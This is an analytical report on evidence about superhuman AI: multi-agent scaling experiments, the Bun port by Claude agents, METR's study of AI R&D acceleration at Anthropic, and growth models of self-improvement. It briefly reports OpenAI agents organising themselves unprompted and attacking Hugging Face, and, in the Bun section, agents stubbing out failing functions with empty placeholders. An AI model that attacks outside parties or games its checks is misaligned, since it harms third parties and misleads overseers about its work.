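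Tests of judgement also become less useful as models approach expert level. If a test treats experts' scores for an argument as correct, a model that judges better than the experts will lose points where it disagrees with them. The best possible result is to match the experts, so the test can't detect judgement better than theirs.

### Six days on an unpublished research question

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, came closer to testing a whole research project. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 six days to work on research questions from two unpublished AI papers. Because nobody had published the answers, the agents couldn't have learned them in training or looked them up. Those papers' authors then graded the results.

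The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the authors rejected both results. A second attempt at one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, ended similarly. This fits METR's tests, in which models are much better at building what a project needs than at the judgement needed to turn it into a convincing result.

Two projects are very little evidence, and the comparison with people is incomplete. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepts about a quarter of submissions. At that rate, two typical human papers would both be rejected more than half the time. The original authors also had their own answers in mind, which could make them notice flaws that other reviewers would miss, or undervalue a different approach. A stronger test would give human teams the same questions and the same six days, then have reviewers grade all the papers without knowing who wrote them.

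### How much room there is above human performance

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that in some tasks, even a far more intelligent system might not do much better than people. Computers could surpass people by so much at chess because the best human moves were a long way from the best possible moves. Narayanan and Kapoor think few real-world tasks are like this. In many other tasks, people may already be close to the limit, because the remaining errors come from chance or from gaps in what anyone knows.

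"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Researchers can test both predictions.

Forecasting shows how such a limit works. Researchers often grade forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose an event has a true probability of 70%.

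| Forecast | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.22 |
| 70% | 0.21 |

A perfect forecaster can't score better than 0.21 on average, while someone who is off by ten percentage points scores 0.22. A superintelligence would therefore have only a tiny advantage over a good human forecaster on questions like this.

But the limit depends on what the forecaster knows. An election may have a 70% chance of going one way given national polls, and a 90% chance given those polls plus thousands of local news stories. A forecaster who knows that the chance is 90% has an expected score of 0.09, well below the minimum of 0.21 for someone who knows only the national polls. People can't read thousands of stories for every question, but an AI system can. The room for improvement therefore depends on how much useful information human forecasters miss, which only a contest can show.

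In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported results from ForecastBench, an ongoing contest in which models and people forecast the same events. Superforecasters, who have excellent records in earlier tournaments, scored 0.081 after adjustment for question difficulty, while the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 (lower is better). If the superforecasters had given exactly the true probabilities, this gap would mean the model was typically off by about 14 percentage points.

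Models had been improving steadily, and the institute projected that they would match superforecasters around November 2026, with an interval from December 2025 to January 2028. In another contest that summer, the Metaculus Cup, a system from the British company Mantic came eighth among mostly human entrants. These results are too old to show how current models compare with the best people. They were consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, and matching superforecasters would be too. To refute it, an AI system would have to beat teams of good forecasters by a clear margin over many questions.

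The evidence on persuasion is less favourable to their argument. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters. In a test with real money, AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. Debaters and canvassers are trained and motivated, so they are much harder to beat than members of the public. A nearly threefold gain would not have been possible if people had been close to the limit of persuasion.

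However, the result doesn't directly contradict the second prediction. Giving to charity costs money, but many people do it willingly and are glad they did. Narayanan and Kapoor raised the same objection to an earlier experiment in which participants could give up a £20 bonus. Persuading someone to hand over her savings or reveal an employer's password would test the prediction more directly, but researchers can't ethically test the most harmful cases. A ratio also doesn't show the absolute size of the effect, since tripling a very small donation rate still leaves most people unpersuaded.

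Even where accuracy has a ceiling, AI may have advantages in speed and cost. A team of superforecasters can study only a limited number of questions in a week, and a canvasser can talk to only one household at a time. An AI system that was only as good as they are at each forecast or conversation could handle thousands at once. It would then have passed human ability by the definitions that include speed and cost.

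## Experiments with many AI systems working together

Running thousands of copies of a model multiplies its output. Some researchers think that enough human-level systems working together would also form a collective superintelligence, able to solve problems that no group of people could.

### Why a group might exceed its members

People take decades to become experts, but an operator can copy an expert model as soon as there are chips to run it on. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if effective compute grew tenfold a year for a decade, developers could run 10 billion copies for each one they run today, more than the world's population. The number would be much smaller if better models needed more compute, or if developers spent most of the new compute on research.

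Copies of one model also start with the same knowledge. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, a post on LessWrong, argues that they would cooperate better than people because each can understand what the others write, and developers can give all of them any further training that one receives. A commenter doubts that training can be shared this way, because new training can damage old skills and merging a million separately trained specialists might not preserve all their abilities. The copies could share written notes instead, but then each would have to find and read the relevant ones.

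Running more copies of an AI system doesn't by itself produce better results. If 1,000 copies each translate a different contract, the work is finished sooner, but each translation is no better than one copy could produce. To be more capable than a single copy, a group has to reach answers that one copy couldn't. It might do this by making so many attempts that a rare success becomes likely, by having copies find each other's mistakes, or by dividing up more material than one copy can keep track of.

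### What limits a group

Some steps can't start until others finish. Suppose a job takes one agent 100 hours, and 10 of those hours go to steps that must follow one another. A thousand agents could finish the other 90 hours in about five minutes, but the job would still take just over 10 hours. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

| Agents | Speed-up if 10% of the job can't be divided | Speed-up if 1% can't be divided |
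|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 times | 9.2 times |
| 100 | 9.2 times | 50 times |
| 1,000 | 9.9 times | 91 times |
| 1,000,000 | 10 times | 100 times |

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) applies the same idea to people who work with AI. In its model, decisions that need human judgement are the part that can't be divided, so adding agents soon stops helping. Faster agents would still shorten the sequential steps, except those that involve waiting for a person or an experiment.

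Communication also takes time and computing power. Ten agents form 45 pairs that might need to talk, and 1,000 agents form 499,500. A manager can reduce the number of conversations but may become overloaded. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that when agents built applications together, each used the fewest tokens in groups of about eight. In larger groups, coordination used more tokens than working together saved.

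Copies of one model also tend to repeat each other's mistakes. Suppose 1,000 agents estimate a quantity and the correlation between any two agents' errors is 0.1. Their average is then only about as accurate as the average of ten fully independent agents, and no number of extra copies can improve on that. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a way to estimate from a small trial whether a group has a ceiling like this or whether new members still add independent evidence. Using different models may help. Researchers at NTT Research and Harvard found that mixed teams did better than teams built from one model, according to destinationCRM's *How Many AI Agents Are Too Many?*

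Finally, the group has to recognise its best answer. If each of 1,000 agents has a 1% chance of solving a problem, about ten will probably succeed. A proof checker would find their solutions immediately, but a vote would probably pick a popular wrong answer. Discussion can also fail, as it did in another part of the NTT and Harvard work, where each agent saw part of a national flag and the group had to agree on the country. Mreža's *Može li biti previše AI agenata?* reports that groups of 16 did best and that larger ones split into camps that reinforced their own guesses. *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026) objects more broadly that human groups show collective stupidity as well as collective intelligence, so we can't assume that a society of AI agents would show only collective intelligence.

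### Dividing a fixed budget

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In one, the agents worked separately and a program joined their outputs. The other three had a coordinator, a debate among equals, or both. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, for a total of 260 combinations. They kept the prompts, tools and total token budget the same, so a team couldn't win just by doing more work.

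| Task | Single agent's success rate | Change with the worst kind of team | Change with the best kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +9.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | +5.6% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| Software repairs | 52.2% | −14.9% | −2.1% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −39.1% |

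The best teams of agents raised the success rate in financial analysis from 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative gain of about 81%. Financial analysis is easy to divide, since one agent can read a company's official filings while another follows the news and a third looks at its operations. Crafting an object in Minecraft, by contrast, takes a few quick steps in a fixed order. A single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and finished, while teams split these steps among different agents and used up their budget on messages.

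Averaged over all tasks, teams of agents did 0.3% worse than a single agent. Teams tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks. Kim and colleagues also report that errors grew by a factor of 17.2 in teams without checking and 4.4 in teams with a coordinator, but these figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused. The share of tasks that failed rose by a factor of at most about 1.3.

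The budget averaged only 4,800 tokens per attempt, or about 1,200 for each member of a four-agent team. Most teams had no more than four agents, the largest had nine, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier. The study is good evidence that splitting a small budget among agents harms performance on sequential tasks, but it shows little about what a large group with a large budget could do.

Other comparisons at equal compute had similar results. The Decoder's *Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* describes tests of text reasoning in which a single agent nearly always matched or beat a team. The researchers attribute this to handoffs between agents, each of which can lose information. Teams did better when the researchers heavily corrupted the input text, which a single agent had trouble filtering.

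In competitive programming, *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) reports that a model scored about 0.49 when it used 160,000 tokens to check and refine one answer, and about 0.45 when it used them for parallel attempts. Refinement eventually stopped helping, but adding parallel attempts at that point raised the score further. This is some evidence that a group of copies can improve beyond the point where one copy stops improving.

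### Larger groups with larger budgets

A developer trying to build a superintelligence wouldn't have to keep the budget fixed. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) reports that a small model's score on the web research benchmark used by Kim and colleagues rose from 38.1% with one agent to 65.3% with sixteen. Cooperating agents beat the same number of independent ones at every group size, so the gain didn't come only from extra attempts. But on software repairs, the scores levelled off after eight agents.

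Coordination overhead also grew more slowly than Kim and colleagues had found. Their fitted formula implies that eight agents need about 15 times as many turns in total as one agent. In the newer experiment, eight agents doing web research needed 5.4 times as many. The experiments differ too much to compare directly, but communication evidently doesn't have to rise steeply as agents are added.

*Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested much larger groups of agents without a manager. Each agent read the shared records, claimed a task, completed and tested it, merged it into the common project and then looked for more work. The groups had six hours to rebuild existing programs from scratch without internet access. All the agents used GPT-5.6 Sol. The table shows the share of tests that the finished programs passed.

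| Agents | Average of five programs | Pandoc, a document converter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.3% | 33.9% |
| 8 | 20.7% | not given |
| 32 | 26.5% | not given |
| 128 | 28.8% | 50.9% |
| 1,024 | not tested | 55.1% |

The agents all had the same instructions, but in the largest group some came to specialise in merging other agents' work. That group used 1,024 times as many agent-hours as the single agent and passed about 1.6 times as many tests. Zhan and colleagues didn't give one agent 6,144 hours, so the experiment shows what a group can do by a deadline, but not whether one agent could eventually do as well.

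The way agents are organized matters as well as their number. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) found that 20 independent agents achieved 60% to 94% of the gain from about 100. Teams whose members communicated kept improving for longer. With 100 agents in total, medium-sized teams did better than 100 separate agents or a single team of 100. At equal cost, teams using a model with 27 billion parameters overtook the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol, so using more agents can sometimes make up for a weaker model.

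Results stop improving much for different reasons. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) found no significant difference in quality between 64 and 256 agents, and about 45% of the largest group did nothing. But quality was already about 0.96 out of 1, which left little for extra agents to improve. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) tested harder, open-ended tasks. On one task, four parallel agents beat a single agent by 21%, but they improved by only 1.2% over the second half of their budget. On a model-training task, they did no better than a single agent. Letting agents communicate didn't prevent the plateau. However, on one task, a team whose agents periodically discarded their history finished 15% ahead of the parallel agents. For agents doing AI research, *AIRA_2* (2026) fits a formula in which the benefit grows with the logarithm of the number of agents.

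### The Bun port

The best-documented large project is the conversion of Bun, a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes supervising up to about 64 copies of Claude as they converted 535,496 lines of code in 11 days. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

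The work could be split among agents because Sumner wanted a close translation that kept the program's structure. The original had 1,448 files, and an agent could translate one without redesigning the rest. Before the main run, he and Claude spent about three hours working out how to express common Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide for the other agents. He then tried the process on three files. Later, the agents divided roughly 16,000 compiler errors by section of the program, and test failures by test file.

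The work was also unusually easy to check. The Rust compiler rejected many kinds of mistake, and Bun already had a test suite with more than a million checks. The suite was written in a third language, TypeScript, so it worked on both versions. Two other copies of Claude, told to look for faults, reviewed each change without seeing the author's reasoning.

Coordination still failed at first. Agents working in the same copy of the project ran commands that interfered with each other's unfinished work, until Sumner banned those commands. Some agents also put empty placeholders in place of functions that didn't compile, so he changed the reviewers' instructions. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the initial translation took about two days, so most of the 11 days went into making the parts work together, which was harder to divide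 among agents.

Sumner puts the cost at about $165,000 and reports 19 known regressions (things the conversion broke), all since fixed. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, so he has an interest in the project's success. But the result is in wide use. Willison (2026), a programmer, found the names of 563 Rust source files in the copy of Anthropic's Claude Code on his own computer.

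The port is strong evidence that a group of agents can do a large job much faster than people when the work can be divided and checked. It's much weaker evidence of superhuman intelligence, because the old program already specified what the new one should do.

### Whether a million agents would be more intelligent

Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that adding agents mainly increases speed. He thinks the gains on harder problems shrink so quickly that even billions of copies of today's models would be unlikely to make repeated breakthroughs. The pandoc results fit this pattern. Each doubling added an average of 2.4 percentage points from 1 to 128 agents, and 1.4 from 128 to 1,024. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* raises a related problem for forecasts of explosive progress, which usually assume that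 any amount of research effort can be applied in parallel.

Naam's case is strong for the models and methods tested so far, but his charts extend the trend to a billion agents, about a million times as many as in the largest group in the Agensh experiment. He acknowledges that there is less experimental data than he would like.

Developers have only recently begun to train models to work in groups. If cooperation improves with training, results from models without that training will underestimate later groups. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* reports that OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents, with tools for sending messages and rewards for reaching goals together. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents divided themselves into teams without instructions to do so, then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ethan Mollick,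 who studies management, had expected people to design organisations for AI agents, but he writes in One Useful Thing's *The Dot and the Swarm* that he was wrong, because agents can learn to organise work themselves. The individual models are improving too, as the economist Noah Smith points out in his introduction to Naam's article.

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is the most impressive result so far from a large group of AI agents, but nobody knows how much the group contributed beyond extra computing time. According to *Avalon-M1* (2026), the researchers moved agents between problems, passed insights from one group to another, and never tried a single agent.

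That time could have been as long as a century, however, since 10,000 agents working for the full 88 hours would have done 880,000 hours of work. Many of them probably duplicated each other's efforts, so a single agent might have needed much less. But even if the group only made the work faster, it may have found in four days a proof that would have taken one copy decades. Genewein and colleagues include a time limit in their definition of superintelligence, so that kind of speed counts by their standard.

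## Observations inside AI companies: how far AI speeds up its own development

AI companies already use their models to develop the next ones. People still direct the work, so this is a weak form of recursive self-improvement, but it could raise AI's general ability above the human level sooner than past trends suggest. The companies hold nearly all the evidence. They have published how much code AI writes, how much faster their staff feel they work, and how much research AI leads. The most direct measure is how fast their models improve, and outsiders knew little about that until METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal records in 2026.

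### Code written by AI

By mid-2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase, according to Tom's Hardware. This is weak evidence of faster research, because it measures who wrote the code, not how long the work took. If checking Claude's code takes engineers as long as writing it themselves would have, the work goes no faster.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026, each engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in earlier years. Anthropic warns that this is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because counting lines measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

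Anthropic's internal tests also show large gains. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded on 76% of the hardest and least specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In another test, each new model tries to make some training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the code roughly three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. Code that engineers have already optimised has much less room for improvement. AlphaEvolve, for example, cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

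### Why faster coding speeds up research by less

Suppose a researcher spends 16 hours of a 40-hour week writing code and the other 24 choosing experiments, waiting for results and working out what they mean. If AI makes her coding eight times faster, the coding takes two hours, and she finishes the same work in 26 hours. Her research is 1.54 times faster. Even if the code appeared instantly, Amdahl's law would limit the speedup to 1.67 times, because the other work would still take 24 hours.

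This calculation assumes that she keeps doing the same work. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. When code is cheap, those experiments become worth trying. Economists often describe such a trade-off with a formula like this one, where 0.4 is the share of her time that originally went to coding:

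research output = code^0.4 × other work^0.6

With eight times as much code and the same amount of other work, output rises by a factor of 8^0.4, or about 2.3. The gain is larger than 1.54 because extra code can partly replace other work. For example, she might run ten rough experiments instead of thinking for a day about which one to run.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, applied several standard economic models to Anthropic's eightfold figure, and all of them implied that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's output. But Kwa assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion. If half of the new code were padding, the formula above would give only a 1.7-fold increase in output.

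### What staff estimate

Staff can consider their whole job when they estimate how much AI helps, but people are poor judges of their own speed. METR (2026) reports that in an early 2025 experiment, AI tools made experienced open-source developers take 19% longer on tasks. In a later experiment, some of the same developers took 18% less time with AI and newly recruited ones took 4% less, though both results were compatible with no effect. METR thinks the true gain could be much higher, because the people and tasks that AI might have helped most tended to be missing from the experiment. It also warns that developers' reports of very large gains can be unreliable.

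Anthropic's staff have reported much larger gains than these. In spring 2026, the company put the productivity gain from Mythos Preview at about four times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says that, taken literally, this would make AI as useful as having every technical employee work four hours for each hour they work now, in meetings and thinking as well as in coding. It considers this very unlikely. *My picture of the present in AI*, written shortly before the Mythos announcement, estimated that AI made research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times faster, up from 1.4 times at the start of the year.

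By October, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. That was double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The figure comes from informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

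Even an accurate estimate of 12 times wouldn't mean that Anthropic's models improve 12 times faster. Researchers tend to run the experiments they consider most promising first, so the extra ones are likely to teach them less. The experiments also compete for the same chips.

### Work that AI leads or finishes alone

Anthropic also reported in September 2026 that Claude had "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. This share can jump even when ability improves smoothly, because Claude may start to meet the standard for "leading" on many tasks at about the same time. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Benjamin Todd extrapolated the company's data and found that Claude would lead most internal research by mid-2027,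 with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. The evidence for that forecast is weak because it consists of half a year of ratings from one company.

OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is to build, by March 2028, an AI researcher that can make progress on deep learning and alignment.

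OpenAI's data on real internal work are less impressive. Its November update shows that its agents still failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks in October. A system with that record can't reliably finish a several-day job on its own, so the words "under human direction" matter in OpenAI's definition.

Naam argues that results like these fall far below forecasts based on benchmarks, and that the best-known charts of AI progress are therefore misleading. The gap is large. If a typical task in OpenAI's data takes a person three hours, the agents' 46% success rate implies a 50% time horizon of about 2.6 hours, using METR's formula with b = 1. The best models' horizon on METR's own tasks is about a working week, roughly 16 times as long.

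One reply is that METR times newcomers to a project, who may take up to ten times as long as experts who know it, which could explain most of the gap. An agent that needs help can also save its user a lot of time, so research could speed up a lot even if agents rarely succeed unaided.

Another reply is that performance on real work is improving quickly. Naam read the data available in September as flat, but in OpenAI's later figures the success rate doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October. Under the same assumptions, the horizon grew from about 0.9 hours to 2.6 hours in seven months, a doubling time of 4.6 months, which is only slightly slower than the recent trend on METR's tasks. If the pattern holds, real work lags behind the benchmarks by a year or more but follows a similar path. But two points don't establish a trend, and staff may have given the agents different kinds of tasks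 in October than in March.

### METR's study of Anthropic

None of these measures directly shows whether models are improving faster. METR looked for evidence of that and published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

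Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on training compute, algorithmic efficiency, staffing, code and spending on agents. METR also held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff. METR did not request or have access to the unreleased models, as Brinsa notes, so its analysis relies on Anthropic's own measurements of what they can do.

METR concluded that by October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate is a judgement based on all the evidence METR saw, and not everyone on the team agreed with it.

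The result surprised many forecasters. METR had reasons to doubt a large acceleration, since research brings diminishing returns and progress depends heavily on growth in computing power. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz.

### How METR estimated the rate of improvement

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models on this index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to METR's report, quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the latest year as it had between October 2023 and October 2025.

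The result depends heavily on unreleased models. After Mythos, Anthropic trained three more models, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, and finished them between July and October. Their scores made a lasting change in the rate of progress more plausible than a single jump. Mowshowitz acknowledges that, with only the public models, one could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that progress otherwise continued at its old rate. METR dated each unreleased model by when most employees could use it, to place it on the same timeline as released models.

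The confidence interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate also depends on how the index spaces tasks by difficulty, because there is no natural unit for how much harder one task is than another. If the hardest tasks are placed further apart, the newest models appear to have improved more. According to Brinsa, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about the spacing, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

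METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports that METR gave two possible explanations. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the later gains. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case the comparison understates its progress.

The rate of progress on Epoch AI's public index hasn't doubled either. The highest score rose by about 17 points a year between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, and by about 15 points a year between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5. Part of Anthropic's acceleration may therefore come from catching up after a slow period, a possibility METR also raises. But the public index omits the unreleased models that provide much of the evidence for faster progress.

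The index also consists mainly of tasks that are easy to check, so even a true doubling might not carry over to open-ended work. METR says it could also have underestimated the acceleration, because some growth rates seem to have risen again recently and the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' effects on real work.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

A company's models can improve faster for reasons unrelated to AI assistance, such as buying more chips, hiring better researchers or making a lucky discovery. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Hiring is harder to rule out, and one person at Anthropic told METR that it was probably the largest factor. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the acceleration came from AI.

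METR believes that other causes played a large role in the acceleration in late 2025, but that AI accounted for most of it by October 2026. Its best guess is about 80%, with great uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the rate of improvement doubled from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the increase, the rate would have been 1.2 without the additional help from AI. That help would therefore have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

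Most of this help comes from AI systems that assist people, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, says that, in METR's view, AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. This is encouraging but limited evidence that incremental engineering is enough, because the present method has produced tools that speed up its improvement, but people still supply the most important ideas.

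### Possible bottlenecks

Faster research could stall if Anthropic ran short of something that AI assistance can't quickly provide. METR looked for limits in algorithmic progress, compute for training and experiments, and data. It found no evidence of a significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months.

Compute for experiments could become a bottleneck. If AI lets researchers design ten times as many experiments but the company has only twice as many chips to run them on, most of the new designs will have to wait. AI could still help by choosing better experiments or reducing the compute each one needs, but beyond that, writing code faster would bring little benefit.

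METR has little confidence in its conclusion about bottlenecks. Its understanding of them changed several times as Anthropic provided more detail. Anthropic also removed the analysis of individual bottlenecks from the public report, so outside researchers can't check whether METR overlooked one. Researchers use growth models to study the separate question of whether the acceleration can sustain itself.

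### How the estimates changed between August and November

In February 2026, Anthropic argued in a report on the risks of its models that automated research posed little danger. METR reviewed the report in May, found the evidence inadequate, and objected that research could accelerate substantially before AI had fully automated it. Estimates of how much AI speeds up its own development rose over the following months.

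| Date in 2026 | Document | Estimated acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public Risk Report | significant, but less than 2 times |
| August | Private version of the same report | just below 2 times |
| September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | at least 1.5 times |
| By early November | System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| 5 November | METR's assessment | about 2 times (1.3 to 3) |

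Benzinga (2026) reported that in August Anthropic was already losing confidence in its estimate, because its most concrete tests had become too easy to measure further gains. The company wrote privately that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", although it thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. According to Brinsa, METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

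The September system card, a document that accompanies a model's release, still didn't report a sustained doubling. The main new evidence after that came from unreleased models. Infobae reports that METR cited these models as the reason its estimate was higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku card. Much of the change therefore reflects data that Anthropic had not yet included, and the rest may reflect a sudden change in how useful AI was.

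Anthropic's August report compared its research with the same work done without AI, whereas METR compared the current rate of improvement with an earlier one. If AI accounts for a speedup of about 1.7 times, as in the calculation above, "less than 2 times faster because of AI" and "twice as fast as before" could both be true. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR nevertheless concluded that the public August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

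The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and said that, from her reading, Anthropic seemed to have crossed it by November.

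### Evidence that outsiders can't check

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages to Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information before publication. METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could say where a removal affected its conclusions, but in some cases it couldn't clearly describe what was missing. It also says much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers who saw it might reach a different conclusion.

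McCandlish accepts that the removals make METR's work harder to check. He argues that a full account of what drives the acceleration would be commercially sensitive and help other companies go faster, worsening the risks that METR is worried about. That concern is reasonable, but the removals leave the public relying on METR's judgement. Readers can examine the 1.9-fold estimate in some detail, but they can't see most of the evidence for the 80% attributed to AI or for the absence of bottlenecks.

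Anthropic also has a financial interest in how people view its progress. When METR's report came out, the company was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month. Rapid progress may attract investors, while evidence that the company has crossed a safety threshold may bring regulation or delay, so the direction of any bias is unclear. METR takes no payment for its work, but AI companies give it free access to their models, and it needs their permission for this kind of study.

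The METR study covers only one company. OpenAI chooses which results from its internal work to publish, and no comparable outside study has tested them. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena could give lawmakers the full report without publishing technical details that competitors could copy.

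## Growth models: whether self-improvement would speed up or fade

An acceleration like the one METR found at Anthropic could start a self-sustaining loop or be temporary. In 1965 Good saw only the first possibility. He argued that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all such work "could design even better machines; there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

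AI self-improvement would not necessarily speed up. Other technologies have also helped to improve themselves. For example, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that better chips run better chip-design software. Whether such a loop speeds up depends on how much each improvement helps with the next one and how much harder the next one is to find.

### Good's argument as an equation

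Economists often describe research with an equation like this one:

dA/dt = c × A^(1−b) × L^a

A is the quality of AI software, or how much useful work developers get from a given set of chips. L is research effort, c is a constant, and dA/dt is how fast the software improves. The exponent a measures how much extra effort helps. If a is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.5 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If b is 0.5 and research effort stays the same, the growth rate falls by 29% each time the software doubles in quality.

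Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed set of chips. When the software doubles in quality, the same chips can do twice as much research, so L grows in proportion to A. Replacing L with A and dividing both sides by A gives

growth rate = c × A^(a−b)

Progress accelerates if a is greater than b and slows down if a is smaller. Each doubling takes 2^(b−a) times as long as the one before. The table shows one case of each, assuming the first doubling takes a year.

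| | a = 0.6, b = 0.5 | a = 0.6, b = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in time from one doubling to the next | about 7% less | about 11% more |
| Second doubling | 11.2 months | 13.3 months |
| Fifth doubling | 9.1 months | 18.2 months |
| Tenth doubling | 6.4 months | 30.6 months |
| Time for all ten (a 1,024-fold improvement) | 7.5 years | 16.7 years |

In the first case, the doublings shorten so steadily that infinitely many would fit into about 15 years. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth, and Ray Solomonoff discussed it in connection with AI as early as 1985. Genewein and colleagues, citing the philosopher David Thorstad, call sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption. They expect that in a finite world, growth would normally slow long before becoming infinite and follow an S-shaped curve. But the curve could still level off far above human ability.

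A fading loop could also achieve a lot before it slowed. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) quotes a scenario from Davidson and Houlden in which 30 equally capable AI systems replace each researcher at a company, and each system thinks 30 times as fast as a person. Research effort would rise 900-fold, and with a = 0.6, progress would at first be about 59 times as fast as before. Even with b = 0.75, the software would have to double 39 times before progress slowed to its old pace. The company would almost certainly run out of possible improvements, or of some input other than research effort, well before then.

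### Whether ideas get harder to find too quickly

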